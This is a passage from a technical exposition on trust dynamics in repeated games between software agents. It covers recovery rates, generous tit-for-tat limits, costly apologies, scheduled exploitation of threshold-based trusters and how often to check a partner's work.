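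Trust also recovers slowly in these simulations, but Shah and Pashea programmed the partners to behave this way. When the agent withholds investment, a trusting partner has a 40 per cent chance of turning hostile in one round. When the agent invests the maximum, a hostile partner has a 5 per cent chance of becoming trusting again. Like Pant and Yu's ratio, this slow recovery is an assumption about trust, so the results can't confirm it.

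### A speed and a limit

A single rate can't describe recovery that has a limit. Suppose a defection lowers V from 2 to 1.4 and the truster will never let it rise above 1.6, however well the partner behaves. V might reach 1.6 in two rounds or in fifty, but the half-life defined for the fixed-rate rule is infinite in both cases, because V never reaches 1.7, the point at which half the loss is regained. A useful description must include the size of the loss, the speed of recovery and the level at which recovery stops.

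In Pant and Yu's model the apparent limit is really a second, slower rate. With the documentation's rule, fading damage and full cooperation, trust in the worked example after t periods is

$$T_t = 1 - 0.57 \times 0.97^t - 0.13 \times 0.90^t.$$

The last term reflects how fast the truster responds to good conduct, and it has nearly vanished after twenty periods. The middle term reflects how fast the truster lets go of the old damage. After ten periods it accounts for 90 per cent of the remaining shortfall. From that point, raising the building rate would help very little, and the partner mostly has to wait.

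A designer can therefore describe forgiveness with two rates if old damage fades, and needs a separate limit on how far trust can recover only if some damage is permanent. A permanent limit above the threshold θ has little effect on the decision to interact, since the truster still deals with the partner. If the limit is below θ, the truster behaves like a grim-trigger player, however fast its trust recovers.

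### Exploiters and accidents

The benefit of losing trust quickly is clearest when a partner builds up trust and then defects permanently. A truster that starts at V = 2 with θ = 0 leaves after 4 defections if α₋ is 0.3, and after 11 if α₋ is 0.1. It therefore loses 7 fewer units at the faster rate.

There is also a good reason for trust to fall faster than it rises: exploiters cooperate too while they are gaining trust, so cooperation is weaker evidence about a partner than defection. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be reliable, cooperating 95 per cent of the time, or opportunistic, cooperating half the time. V starts at 1.18, and by Bayes' rule a cooperation raises it by 0.21, while a defection lowers it by 0.55, which is 2.6 times as much. This asymmetry does not distort V, because the truster also expects cooperation 2.6 times as often as defection.

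A fixed ratio of rates does distort it. If α₋ is three times α₊ and the partner cooperates at random with probability p, average trust settles at the level that would be correct for a partner with a cooperation probability of

$$\frac{p}{p + 3(1-p)}.$$

When trust is lost faster than it returns, V no longer equals the expected value of an interaction, which is how it was defined. For a partner that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, V averages 1.25 instead of the true value of 1.7, as if the partner cooperated only 75 per cent of the time. Average trust is positive only if the partner cooperates in more than 60 per cent of rounds, although the truster gains from anything above 33 per cent.

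The bias may be deliberate, since a truster that requires its partners to cooperate 60 per cent of the time is harder to exploit. The truster can set the same requirement with equal rates and a threshold of θ = 0.8, the true value of a partner that cooperates 60 per cent of the time. This keeps V correct for other purposes, such as comparing two partners or deciding how much a contract is worth.

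Accidents lower trust much more when the truster also keeps a damage record. Suppose a partner means to cooperate but accidentally commits a full-strength violation in 5 per cent of rounds. Each round, on average, 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 of the undamaged part becomes damaged and 3 per cent of the existing damage fades, so R averages 0.5 in the long run. Under the documentation's rule, with no dependence, trust in this partner averages 0.43, compared with 0.86 under the same unequal rates and no ceiling. The ceiling therefore lowers trust far more than the 3:1 ratio does.

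The shape of the signal also penalises partners heavily for frequent small mistakes. Because tanh flattens out, three contributions that are each 1 unit below the baseline lower trust by 54 per cent in total, while a single contribution 3 units below lowers it by only 30 per cent. A truster with these settings would lose more trust in a translator that made three small mistakes than in one that cheated it badly once.

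In simulations in *Trust Dynamics*, agents that cooperated at random levels averaging 48 per cent ended with trust of 0.07, while agents that cooperated at a constant 55 per cent ended with 0.99 and earned almost three times as much. The documentation attributes the difference to consistency, but the steady agents also cooperated more. If the baseline lay between 48 and 55 per cent, the steady agents would never have sent a negative signal.

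Large losses of trust are well justified when a defection reveals more about a partner than a cooperation does, but poorly justified when a designer fixes the ratio of loss to gain in advance. A lasting limit on how far trust can recover is even harder to justify, unless another violation would do so much harm that the truster should never risk it. Trust that falls quickly can support cooperation if each fall matches what the violation reveals about the partner, and if the effect of old violations fades fast enough for a partner that sometimes lapses to regain trust.

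## How much forgiveness sustains cooperation when agents make mistakes

Game theorists usually measure forgiveness as a probability instead of a rate. A player's generosity, q, is the probability that it cooperates right after the other player defects. A player that always retaliates has q = 0, and one that always cooperates has q = 1. If q is too low, a single mistake can ruin a good relationship, and if it is too high, defecting becomes profitable. In the donation game, we can calculate how much generosity is enough and how much is too much.

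### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so its q is 0. Suppose that the translating agent and the fact-checking agent both play tit-for-tat, and that a translation job times out in round 10:

| Round | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Translator** | cooperates | defects by mistake | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
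| **Fact-checker** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

Each agent is now retaliating for the other's last retaliation. Each receives 3 and −1 in alternate rounds, averaging 1 per round instead of 2, until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake may restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to make both agents defect in every round.

To find how often such players cooperate in the long run, suppose that each does the opposite of what it intends in 5 per cent of rounds. Both players always return cooperation, and they forgive a defection with probability q. After its partner cooperates, a player then cooperates with probability 0.95. After its partner defects, the probability is 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q), or 0.05 + 0.9q. If x is the long-run share of rounds in which each player cooperates, then

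$$x = 0.95\,x + (0.05 + 0.9q)(1-x), \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{0.05+0.9q}{0.10+0.9q}.$$

Two tit-for-tat players therefore cooperate only half the time. This holds however rare mistakes are, as long as they happen in both directions, because when mistakes are rarer, each one also takes longer to repair. The table also lists the payoffs per round, including those against a partner that always intends to defect.

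| Generosity q | Cooperation between two such players | Payoff to each | Payoff to a constant defector | Generous player's payoff against that defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 1.47 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| 1/3 | 87.5% | 1.75 | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| 2/3 | 93% | 1.86 | 1.95 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 95% | 1.90 | 2.80 | −0.80 |

A little generosity produces most of the benefit. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.47 units a round, while raising it from 1/3 to 2/3 adds only 0.11.

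In practice, mistakes may happen in only one direction, since a job can time out but an agent rarely does careful work by accident. Then two tit-for-tat players eventually defect forever, because no accident restores cooperation. Generous players are much less affected, and still cooperate in 86 per cent of rounds at q = 1/3. Tit-for-tat does better in short relationships, because many end before the first mistake. At δ = 0.9, with mistakes in both directions, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in 74 per cent of rounds, while two players with q = 1/3 cooperate in 89 per cent.

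### The limit on generosity

At q = 2/3, a constant defector gets 1.95 units a round, slightly more than the 1.86 it would get by adopting the generous strategy itself. This level of generosity is just above the limit when agents make mistakes. Without mistakes it is exactly at the limit, which is

$$q \le 1-\frac{c}{b}.$$

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation and forgives defections with the highest probability that still sustains cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain this limit by what a player gains from cooperating once more. Cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c, but a generous partner then cooperates for certain in the next round instead of with probability q. If the partner's cooperation is worth b, the average gain is (1 − q)b, and cooperating is worthwhile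 only if this is at least c.

When q is exactly 1 − c/b, the partner does equally well by cooperating or defecting. In the running example, a constant defector receives 3 units in two thirds of rounds, an average of 2 per round, the same as a cooperator. A designer who wants partners to prefer cooperation should therefore choose a lower q. At q = 1/3, the partner gives up 1 unit and gains 2 for each extra act of cooperation.

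Mistakes lower the limit because they make a player's responses depend less on what its partner did. With 5 per cent errors in both directions, the difference between the two responses shrinks by a tenth, so the condition becomes 0.9(1 − q)b ≥ c, and q can be at most 0.63. Wolfe and Plotkin write the limit as 1 − c/b − ε, where ε is the error rate. This is the same limit, but it comes to 0.617 because their q also counts accidental cooperation.

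Discounting lowers the limit on q further because the reward for cooperating arrives a round later. Without mistakes, the condition is δ(1 − q) ≥ c/b. At q = 0 this is the same as the condition for cooperating against grim trigger, δ ≥ c/b, so there is room for generosity only if δ exceeds c/b. With δ = 0.9 and 5 per cent errors, q can be at most 0.59. If a careful job is worth only 1.2 units instead of 3, the limit is 0.17 without mistakes or discounting. With both, cooperation isn't worthwhile even against tit-for-tat.

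### From generosity to trust

Generosity takes effect immediately and depends only on the partner's last move. A player with q = 1/3 is equally likely to forgive a defection whether the partner had cooperated or defected a hundred times before. Trust depends on the whole history, except at α = 1, where a truster with a threshold θ between −1 and 2 plays tit-for-tat.

At α = 0.2 and θ = 0, a truster that starts at V = 2 stops cooperating only after five straight defections, so it doesn't retaliate for isolated mistakes. But a partner can defect every other round without bringing V below zero, so a fixed threshold with a slow learning rate is more generous than the limit allows.

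Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, work out how strictly a player with a longer memory has to respond. They study players that remember a partner's last n moves, in an endless game without mistakes. If a player only counts defections, it can sustain full cooperation exactly when it always cooperates with a partner that has a clean record, and its probability of cooperating after k remembered defections is at most

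$$1-\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{c}{b}.$$

With n = 5 and c/b = 1/3, each remembered defection must lower the probability of cooperating by at least 6.7 percentage points on average, from 100 per cent with a clean record to at most 67 per cent after five defections. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, fails the test for n = 2 because a partner can alternate between defecting and cooperating without penalty.

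A player that also remembers the order of moves can fully forgive a defection at first and respond to it one round later. With a memory of two rounds and c/b = 1/3, it can cooperate with probability 1 if the defection was the latest move and 2/3 if it was the move before that. Only the average of these two probabilities matters, and it must be at most 5/6.

The same reasoning gives a rule for V. The truster cooperates with certainty at V = 2, and its probability of cooperating falls by 1/9 for each unit of trust below that, reaching 2/3 at V = −1. The shortfall in trust after one defection sums to 3 units whatever α is, so a defection loses the partner 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 of a cooperation. That loss is worth 1 unit, the same amount the partner saved by defecting. This works only if the truster keeps watching its partner and revising V even in rounds when the truster itself defects.

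At α = 1, this rule is generous tit-for-tat with q = 2/3. At α = 0.2, the truster cooperates with probability 93 per cent right after a first defection and spreads the penalty over many rounds. With 5 per cent errors, it cooperates with a copy of itself in 93 per cent of rounds in the long run, whatever its learning rate. A lower learning rate gives it a longer memory, so it responds more firmly to a long record of defection than to one slip.

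The truster can follow the same rule by drawing a new threshold in every round and cooperating if V is above it. In two thirds of rounds, the threshold is below −1, so the truster cooperates however low its trust is. In the remaining rounds, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2. A trust rule with a threshold can therefore behave like a generous strategy if the threshold varies at random.

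Variation of this kind can also come from the payoffs. In *Interpersonal trust* (Meylahn, den Boer and Mandjes, 2024), agents use a fixed learning rate to update their belief that others will cooperate, and face new random payoffs each time they play. The payoffs determine how confident an agent must be before it cooperates, so an observer who can't see them sees the agent cooperate with a probability that rises with its belief. Meylahn and colleagues prove that everyone in such a population eventually either always cooperates or always defects. Agents whose belief is zero never cooperate, so a population close to that point can stay there forever. The paper studies a coordination game, in which matching the other player's action is always best, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the donation game. But it illustrates why a random threshold should sometimes be below the lowest possible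 level of trust.

The partner's patience matters more when the truster learns slowly, because retaliation arrives later. At δ = 0.9 and without mistakes, generous tit-for-tat can cooperate with probability 63 per cent after a defection and still make defecting unprofitable. A truster with α = 0.2 has to let its probability of cooperating fall to 48 per cent at V = −1. With α below about 0.056, no straight-line rule is strict enough to deter defection, even if the truster never cooperates at V = −1. A slow learning rate therefore protects a relationship from mistakes only if the relationship is likely to last long enough for the loss of trust to outweigh the partner's gain from defecting.

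In evolutionary simulations with memories of one to three rounds, Glynatsi and colleagues found that longer memory raised cooperation among players that used the order of moves, but not among players that only counted them. V is between the two, since it gives recent moves more weight but loses their exact order. Generosity can weaken strategies that act on an estimate of the partner. *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) finds that a version of tit-for-tat that uses Bayesian inference about its partner can resist fewer competing strategies as it becomes more generous.

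### Retaliation that ends

A player can also forgive on a schedule, by retaliating for a set time and then cooperating again whatever the partner has done. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) tested such a strategy, called Forgiver, in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. It cooperates until the partner defects, defects once in return, and then cooperates again even if the partner has kept defecting. In terms of trust, Forgiver offers a trial interaction after every round of retaliation.

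They compared all 26 strategies that a player can follow using at most two internal states, such as "cooperating" and "retaliating". The players took turns to move. With b = 3, c = 1 and 5 per cent errors, games of 100 moves each gave these average totals:

| Strategy | Against itself | Against a constant defector | Defector's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 190.0 | −80.0 | 280.0 |
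| Forgiver | 174.8 | −36.1 | 148.4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 106.5 | −35.0 | 144.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 104.5 | 5.1 | 24.8 |
| Grim trigger | 28.1 | 9.5 | 11.5 |

Two Forgivers get 92 per cent of the payoff that two unconditional cooperators get. A constant defector can exploit Forgiver but still gets a lower payoff than another Forgiver would, so defecting is not worthwhile. Tit-for-tat is much harder to exploit but does badly against itself because neither player can correct a mistake. When tit-for-tat players move in turn, one error makes both of them defect until the next error.

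Zagorsky and colleagues simulated populations in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. From 10,000 random starting mixtures, 77 per cent ended in a stable mix of strategies that was 83 per cent Forgiver. Another 18 per cent ended with only grim trigger and 5 per cent with only constant defectors. Forgiver doesn't take over completely because unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players can coexist with it.

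These results depend heavily on the value of cooperation. The Forgiver alliance won from 93 per cent of starting points at b = 5, but from only 33 per cent at b = 2. In an endless game, constant defectors cannot invade a population of Forgivers if

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{2+\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

where ε is the error rate. At 5 per cent errors the ratio has to exceed 2.3. With b = 3 and c = 1, Forgiver can resist defectors as long as the error rate stays below about 15 per cent. More mistakes make forgiveness more useful, but they also make it harder to sustain.

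The other strategy in the table, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. It fails against itself here but does well when both players move at the same time. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) prove that with simultaneous moves, rare mistakes and very patient players, win-stay, lose-shift can repel invasions up to a certain size by any mixture of other strategies. They also prove that no unforgiving strategy, including grim trigger and constant defection, can do this. This supports forgiveness in general, but the best way to forgive depends on the order of moves.

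Limited retaliation can sustain cooperation even when a game has a deadline. In *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021) study games in which players choose an action early and can revise it at random moments, but only the actions in place at the deadline determine their payoffs, similar to bidding in an online auction. Players follow a plan that becomes less cooperative as the deadline approaches. If somebody deviates, both defect for a fixed fraction k of the remaining time and then return to the plan. With k = 0.2, a deviation 100 minutes before the deadline leads to 20 minutes of retaliation, and one 10 minutes before it leads to 2 minutes.

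The plan is an equilibrium if, at every moment, the expected gain from deviating is no larger than the expected loss from retaliation. The gain counts only if the deviator has no further chance to revise before the deadline, since otherwise retaliation replaces the profitable outcome. Very close to the deadline, too little time remains for retaliation to deter anyone, so Hao and colleagues accept an approximate equilibrium there. They report that limited retaliation was more robust than grim trigger in the two games they simulated, a prisoner's dilemma and a model of competing firms.

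The same comparison shows that little retaliation is needed in the open-ended donation game. Suppose both players defect for one round after any failure and then start again. A deviator gains 1 unit now and loses 2 in the next round, so one round of retaliation is enough if δ is at least 1/2. With 5 per cent errors, the pair cooperates in about 87 per cent of rounds, roughly as often as two players with q = 1/3. However, both players must notice every failure, or one will cooperate while the other retaliates.

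### How agents learn to be generous

An equilibrium can exist without agents ever reaching it. In the simulations of Nowak and Sigmund (1992), which Wolfe and Plotkin summarise, populations usually ended in constant defection. Generous tit-for-tat took over only occasionally, after ordinary tit-for-tat had created the conditions for it. *Reactive Strategies* (Júnior, da Silva and Wardil, 2014) shows that generous tit-for-tat wins only if the number of competing strategies is not too large, and that defection wins otherwise.

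In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016), evolution most favours generous strategies when c/b is below 1/4 and constant defection when it is above 2/5. The running example, with c/b = 1/3, is between these regions, so its theoretical limit of q = 2/3 doesn't guarantee that generosity will evolve.

Wolfe and Plotkin study agents that learn instead of copying one another. Each of 2,500 agents starts with a random probability p of cooperating after its partner cooperates and a random probability q of cooperating after its partner defects. In every step, each agent plays against the whole population and then changes its p and q in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. Wolfe and Plotkin's "learning rate" is how fast an agent changes its strategy, which is different from the rate α at which it revises its trust in a partner.

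With b = 1 and c = 0.5, forgiveness (q) at first falls to its minimum in every population. Agents with random strategies are on average no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so an agent that cooperates with them loses c and gains nothing in return. Every agent therefore starts to lower both p and q.

The outcome depends on how many agents still return cooperation after this collapse. If all agents learn at the same rate, too few do, and the population ends in constant defection. If learning rates vary, the fast learners become defectors first. By the time the slow learners reduce their own cooperation, they are surrounded by defectors and rarely have a chance to return cooperation, so their p hardly affects their payoff. They stop forgiving but keep a high p. They later make cooperation profitable again, and the population moves to generous tit-for-tat, with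 q close to 1/2.

Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. Populations that started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after switching to a low uniform rate, while those that started with a uniform rate still ended in defection after switching to varied rates. Variation therefore matters mainly during the collapse, when it preserves agents that return cooperation.

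Varied rates also helped populations recover from later disturbances. After some agents' strategies changed at random, populations returned to full reciprocity in all 500 simulations with varied rates and in none of the 500 with a uniform rate. Generous tit-for-tat is fragile because it is exactly at the limit where partners are indifferent. If the agents become slightly more generous, their partners gain by exploiting them, which is another reason for a designer to choose a lower q.

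Small random errors in learning can restore forgiveness, as varied learning rates do. They led a population with a uniform learning rate to something close to generous tit-for-tat, although two such agents learning with only each other still ended in mutual defection. A designer who deploys many copies of one learning program could therefore vary their learning rates or add a little noise to their learning. The simulations are too simple to show which would work better in practice, since each agent knows exactly how a small change in strategy would affect its average payoff against everyone else.

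### Apologies that cost something

Generosity has to be limited because a player can't tell a mistake from a deliberate defection. An apology might help the player distinguish them, but only if deliberate defectors don't find it worthwhile to apologise too. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* describes a theory in which an apology is a credible signal when the apologiser gives up more than an exploiter would gain by deceiving the victim. An offender who wants to continue the relationship can recover that loss through later cooperation. Just saying "I'm sorry" doesn't meet this standard, and a software agent gives up practically nothing by saying it.

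In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) study apologies that require a payment, using a repeated donation game with benefit b = 2, cost c = 1 and an average of ten rounds. Before the first round, an agent can pay 0.25 units to propose a deal that both cooperate in every round. Whoever breaks the deal first pays the other 4 units, and the deal ends. Agents make mistakes, and in each generation they tend to imitate those with higher payoffs.

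Without apologies, the most successful agents propose a deal, keep to it, and defect in all remaining rounds once somebody breaks it. This revenge raises cooperation overall because it discourages agents from breaking deals, but it also lets one mistake end a good relationship. Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016), in *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness*, point out that such strict software agents would be a nuisance to their users, who would have to keep settling the agents' disputes.

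Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let an offender save the deal by paying the victim an apology of γ units. An apologetic agent that defects in every round gets b − γ from a forgiving cooperator, while an honest partner gets b − c. Dishonesty therefore pays whenever γ is less than c:

| Apology γ | Honest partner's payoff per round | Payoff from always defecting and apologising | Victim's payoff per round |
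| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When apologising costs less than the threshold, agents that make deals, defect constantly and keep apologising take over the population, and cooperation falls below the level that revenge alone would achieve. Above the threshold, the most successful agents cooperate, apologise for their mistakes and forgive others who apologise, and cooperation rises well above the revenge-only level when mistakes are frequent.

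The exact threshold for γ depends on who bears the cost of proposing the deal. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues compare two strategies by adding each one's payoff against itself to its payoff against the other, assuming no mistakes. By this measure, honest proposers beat dishonest proposers when γ is above c. Dishonest agents that only accept deals avoid the cost of proposing, so honest proposers beat them only when γ is above c plus three quarters of that cost, or about 1.19 in this model.

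An apology can also be too large. The apologetic strategy does best when γ is between c and the 4-unit penalty for ending the deal. At an error rate of 10 per cent, revenge becomes the better choice again when γ reaches about 7. When agents can choose both how much to offer and how much to demand, those that demand a larger apology than they would offer always do badly. Apologies also seem to depend on there being a deal. According to *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, they are uncommon between agents that have made no commitment to each other, especially when apologising is costly.

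If an apology is a payment in the same units as the payoffs, a truster can include it in V without a special rule. In the running example, a defection followed by an apology of 1.5 units gives the truster 0.5 instead of −1. With α = 0.2, its trust falls from 2 to 1.7 instead of 1.4. A partner that always defects and apologises has a true V of γ − c, which is positive only if the apology is larger than the cost of cooperating. A truster with θ = 0 therefore applies the same threshold as the evolutionary model. At γ = 0.5, it stops cooperating after eight rounds of defection and apology, whereas the forgiving agents in the model accept every apology that meets the set amount.

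Forgiveness can sustain cooperation among agents that make mistakes if they resume cooperating soon enough for the effects of mistakes to fade, but still make every defector lose at least as much as it gains by defecting.

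## Exploiting a trusting partner, and how much to check

A truster with a threshold of zero cooperates whenever it expects to do better by cooperating than by staying away. This test is too weak, because a partner that knows the rule can defect repeatedly while keeping the truster's trust above zero.

### Defecting on a schedule

Take a truster with α = 0.2 and θ = 0, and a partner that defects every second round. Let L be the truster's trust just after a defection. The next cooperation raises it to 0.8L + 0.4, and the defection after that lowers it to

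$$0.8\,(0.8L+0.4)-0.2 = 0.64L+0.12.$$

Trust settles where this equals L, at 1/3. It then alternates between 0.33 after each defection and 0.67 after each cooperation, so the truster never stops cooperating. The partner gets 2 and 3 in alternate rounds, averaging 2.5, while the truster gets 2 and −1, averaging 0.5. Both would get 2 per round if the partner always cooperated.

Other schedules work in the same way. Trust's shortfall below 2 shrinks by 20 per cent each round, and each defection adds 0.6 to it. If the partner defects once every k rounds, the shortfall right after a defection settles at

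$$\frac{0.6}{1-0.8^k}.$$

The truster stays as long as the shortfall is no more than 2 − θ, which is 1 when θ = 1. Defecting every fourth round gives a shortfall of 1.02, just over this limit, while defecting every fifth round gives 0.89, so the partner can defect at most once every five rounds.

| Threshold θ | Most frequent regular defection | Partner's payoff per round | Truster's payoff per round | Straight defections that end full trust |
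| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | every 2nd round | 2.50 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.5 | every 3rd round | 2.33 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 1 | every 5th round | 2.20 | 1.40 | 2 |
| 1.3 | every 9th round | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 1.5 | never | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |

A partner that tracks the truster's trust exactly can do slightly better with an irregular schedule, defecting in nine out of sixteen rounds at θ = 0 and two out of nine at θ = 1.

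### Where to set the threshold

Game theorists have a stricter test than positive expected value. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) defines a "partner" strategy as one that aims to share the payoff from mutual cooperation, and that leaves a co-player who defects with less than that payoff. In the donation game, nobody should be able to get more than 2 a round from such a player. Trusters with θ = 0 and θ = 1 both fail this test, because they let a co-player get 2.5 and 2.2 respectively. Nor are they "rival" strategies, which *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) describes as never letting a co-player get more than the player itself.

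Raising a fixed threshold reduces exploitation but can't eliminate it without making the truster very harsh. If θ is below 1.4, the truster tolerates one defection from a fully trusted partner, which can then wait for trust to recover and defect again. If θ is above 1.4, the truster leaves after a single defection, as a grim-trigger player would. With θ = 1, the truster leaves after two slips in a row, so its relationship with an honest partner that slips in 5 per cent of rounds lasts at most 420 rounds on average.

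A randomly varying threshold, like the one that reproduces generous tit-for-tat, avoids this dilemma if it is strict enough to leave a defecting partner worse off.

The truster should set the threshold, whatever its form, relative to b − c, the payoff from fair cooperation. A fixed figure such as θ = 1 is too strict in some games and too lenient in others. If a careful job is worth 1.2 units, fair cooperation yields only 0.2, so θ = 1 rules out every partner. If it is worth 10 units, fair cooperation yields 9, and a partner can defect every second round without trust falling below 1. The truster should also allow for mistakes, since an honest partner that slips in 5 per cent of rounds is worth 1.85 rather than 2.

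If the partner has settled into its schedule and won't change it, a truster with no other partner is better off staying for 0.5 a round than leaving for nothing. But the partner chose that schedule because the truster would accept it. A truster that is known to leave at θ = 1 gets 1.4 from the same partner without ever having to leave. This works only if the truster is willing to follow its rule even when leaving makes it worse off.

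### When the partner adapts to the truster's rule

The formula for trust, V = E[v | h, x, a], depends on the action the truster plans to take next. With an adaptive partner this isn't enough, because the partner responds to the truster's whole rule, including its threshold and learning rate. If σ stands for that rule, the expectation should be

$$V_\sigma = \mathbb{E}[\,v \mid h, x, \sigma\,].$$

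If a partner defects on a regular schedule, as often as the truster will tolerate, this averages 0.5 under θ = 0 and 1.4 under θ = 1. A record gathered under θ = 0 contains no evidence about the 1.4 average. If the truster just raised its threshold to 1, it would leave at once, because its trust is at most 0.67, and it would never find out what the partner does under the new rule.

Learning theorists have studied the same problem using regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what it could have earned. Ordinary regret holds the other side's past moves fixed. Against the alternating partner, a truster that had always defected would have alternately received 3 and 0, an average of 1.5 a round, so its regret for cooperating is 1 unit a round. This suggests that it should have defected, but the partner would probably then have stopped cooperating.

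Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret is inadequate when the other side adapts. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's result with what it would have earned if the other side had responded to a different policy. The truster's policy regret compared with using θ = 1 is 0.9 a round, so it should raise the threshold.

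No learning method can guarantee that its average policy regret shrinks to zero against an opponent with unlimited memory. An opponent playing grim trigger, for example, never cooperates again after one defection, so a single experiment ruins every later round. The learner can succeed if the opponent's memory is limited. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes a technique that divides the rounds into blocks longer than that memory, which gives the opponent time to respond to each choice. A truster could likewise try each threshold for long enough to see how its partner adjusts. Learners designed to minimise ordinary regret are still common, however, according to *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025).

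*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that a partner can get nearly its Stackelberg value from a no-regret learner. The Stackelberg value is the most the partner could get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner choose the best reply. Suppose the truster chooses only between cooperating and staying away. If the partner commits to cooperating in just over one third of rounds, V is barely positive, so the truster's best reply is to cooperate. The partner then gets nearly 2.67 a round and the truster gets almost nothing.

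Deng and colleagues prove that the partner can't do better than this in the long run when the learner has only two actions. With three or more, the partner can do better in some games if the learner tends to choose whichever action has earned the most so far. The partner can then predict the learner's next move from those past totals alone, and can influence the totals through its own actions. An adaptive partner has a similar opportunity whenever the truster's choice depends predictably on V.

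### Trust as checking less

In the donation game so far, the truster has learned the value of every job without effort. In practice, somebody has to read the translation closely to know whether it is good. When checking takes effort, trust can also be defined as checking a partner's work less often.

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models this definition in a repeated donation game with benefit b = 2 and cost c = 1. Checking whether a partner cooperated reduces a player's payoff by 0.25 units. Tit-for-tat players check in every round, while players that always cooperate or always defect never check.

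Their trust-based cooperator, TUC, starts as a tit-for-tat player that checks every round. It begins to trust its partner once it has seen three more cooperations than defections. From then on it always cooperates, and it checks only a quarter of rounds, chosen at random. If a check reveals a defection, TUC goes back to tit-for-tat.

The model also includes a strategy designed to exploit TUC. The trust-based defector, TUD, cooperates until its partner trusts it and then always defects. Han and colleagues assume that TUD knows exactly when this happens, which is the worst case for a trusting player. Their payoff formulas give these totals for a relationship of fifty rounds:

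| Player | Partner | Player's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 37.5 |
| TUC | TUC | 46.3 |
| TUD | TUC | 10.25 |
| TUC | TUD | −12.5 |

TUD gets an average of four successful defections before TUC catches it, but loses many more rounds of cooperation. TUC loses 4 units to those defections and another 10.75 to further checks on a partner it already knows to be a defector. If TUC left instead, its total loss would be only 1.75, so the model overstates how much TUC has to lose from being exploited.

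Han and colleagues simulated 100 players to find out which strategies spread. Players tended to copy those with higher payoffs and occasionally tried another strategy at random. TUC was the most common strategy when each check reduced the checker's payoff by up to about 0.3 units, although tit-for-tat did about as well when checks didn't reduce it at all. When the reduction was large, constant defection was the most common.

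Raising the stakes, by multiplying all the game's payoffs while keeping the cost of a check fixed, helped TUC up to a point. In relationships averaging twenty rounds, constant defection was most common at very low stakes, where a check cost too much relative to the benefit of cooperation, and TUD was most common at very high stakes. Longer relationships let TUC succeed over a wider range of stakes, because more rounds of cooperation made up for the losses to TUD.

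### How often to check

A truster that checks too often wastes resources, and one that checks too rarely invites defection. In the running example, with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose the truster cooperates, checks a fraction f of rounds at random, and defects forever once it finds a defection. A defection gains the partner 1 unit. With probability f, it also loses the partner all future cooperation, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worthwhile for the partner when

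$$f \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2\delta}.$$

At δ = 0.9, checking 5.6 per cent of rounds is enough, while at δ = 0.5 the truster must check half of them. Milder punishment requires more checks. A truster that defects only once for each defection it finds behaves like generous tit-for-tat with q = 1 − f, and at δ = 0.9 it must check at least 37 per cent of rounds.

Han and colleagues likewise found that TUC did best at an intermediate frequency of checking, except when checks were free. If TUC checked too rarely, tit-for-tat took over when the cost of a check was low, TUD when it was moderate, and constant defection when it was very high. If each strategy is scored by adding its payoff against itself to its payoff against the other, TUC appears to need to check about 8 per cent of rounds to beat TUD in the study's fifty-round game.

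Trust can therefore reduce cooperation. When checking lowered payoffs only slightly and TUC rarely checked, populations cooperated less with the trust-based strategies available than without them. TUC's infrequent checks let TUD spread, whereas tit-for-tat players on their own would have checked often enough to prevent this.

### Other games and mistakes

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to all symmetric two-player social dilemmas. TUC was common in the prisoner's dilemma (which includes the donation game), the stag hunt, and the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

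TUC's presence increased cooperation most when the temptation to defect was high, but made little difference in the stag hunt when players made no mistakes. In that case, reciprocal players are useful mainly for getting cooperation started. Unconditional cooperators then take over, since they get the same benefits without losing any payoff to checks.

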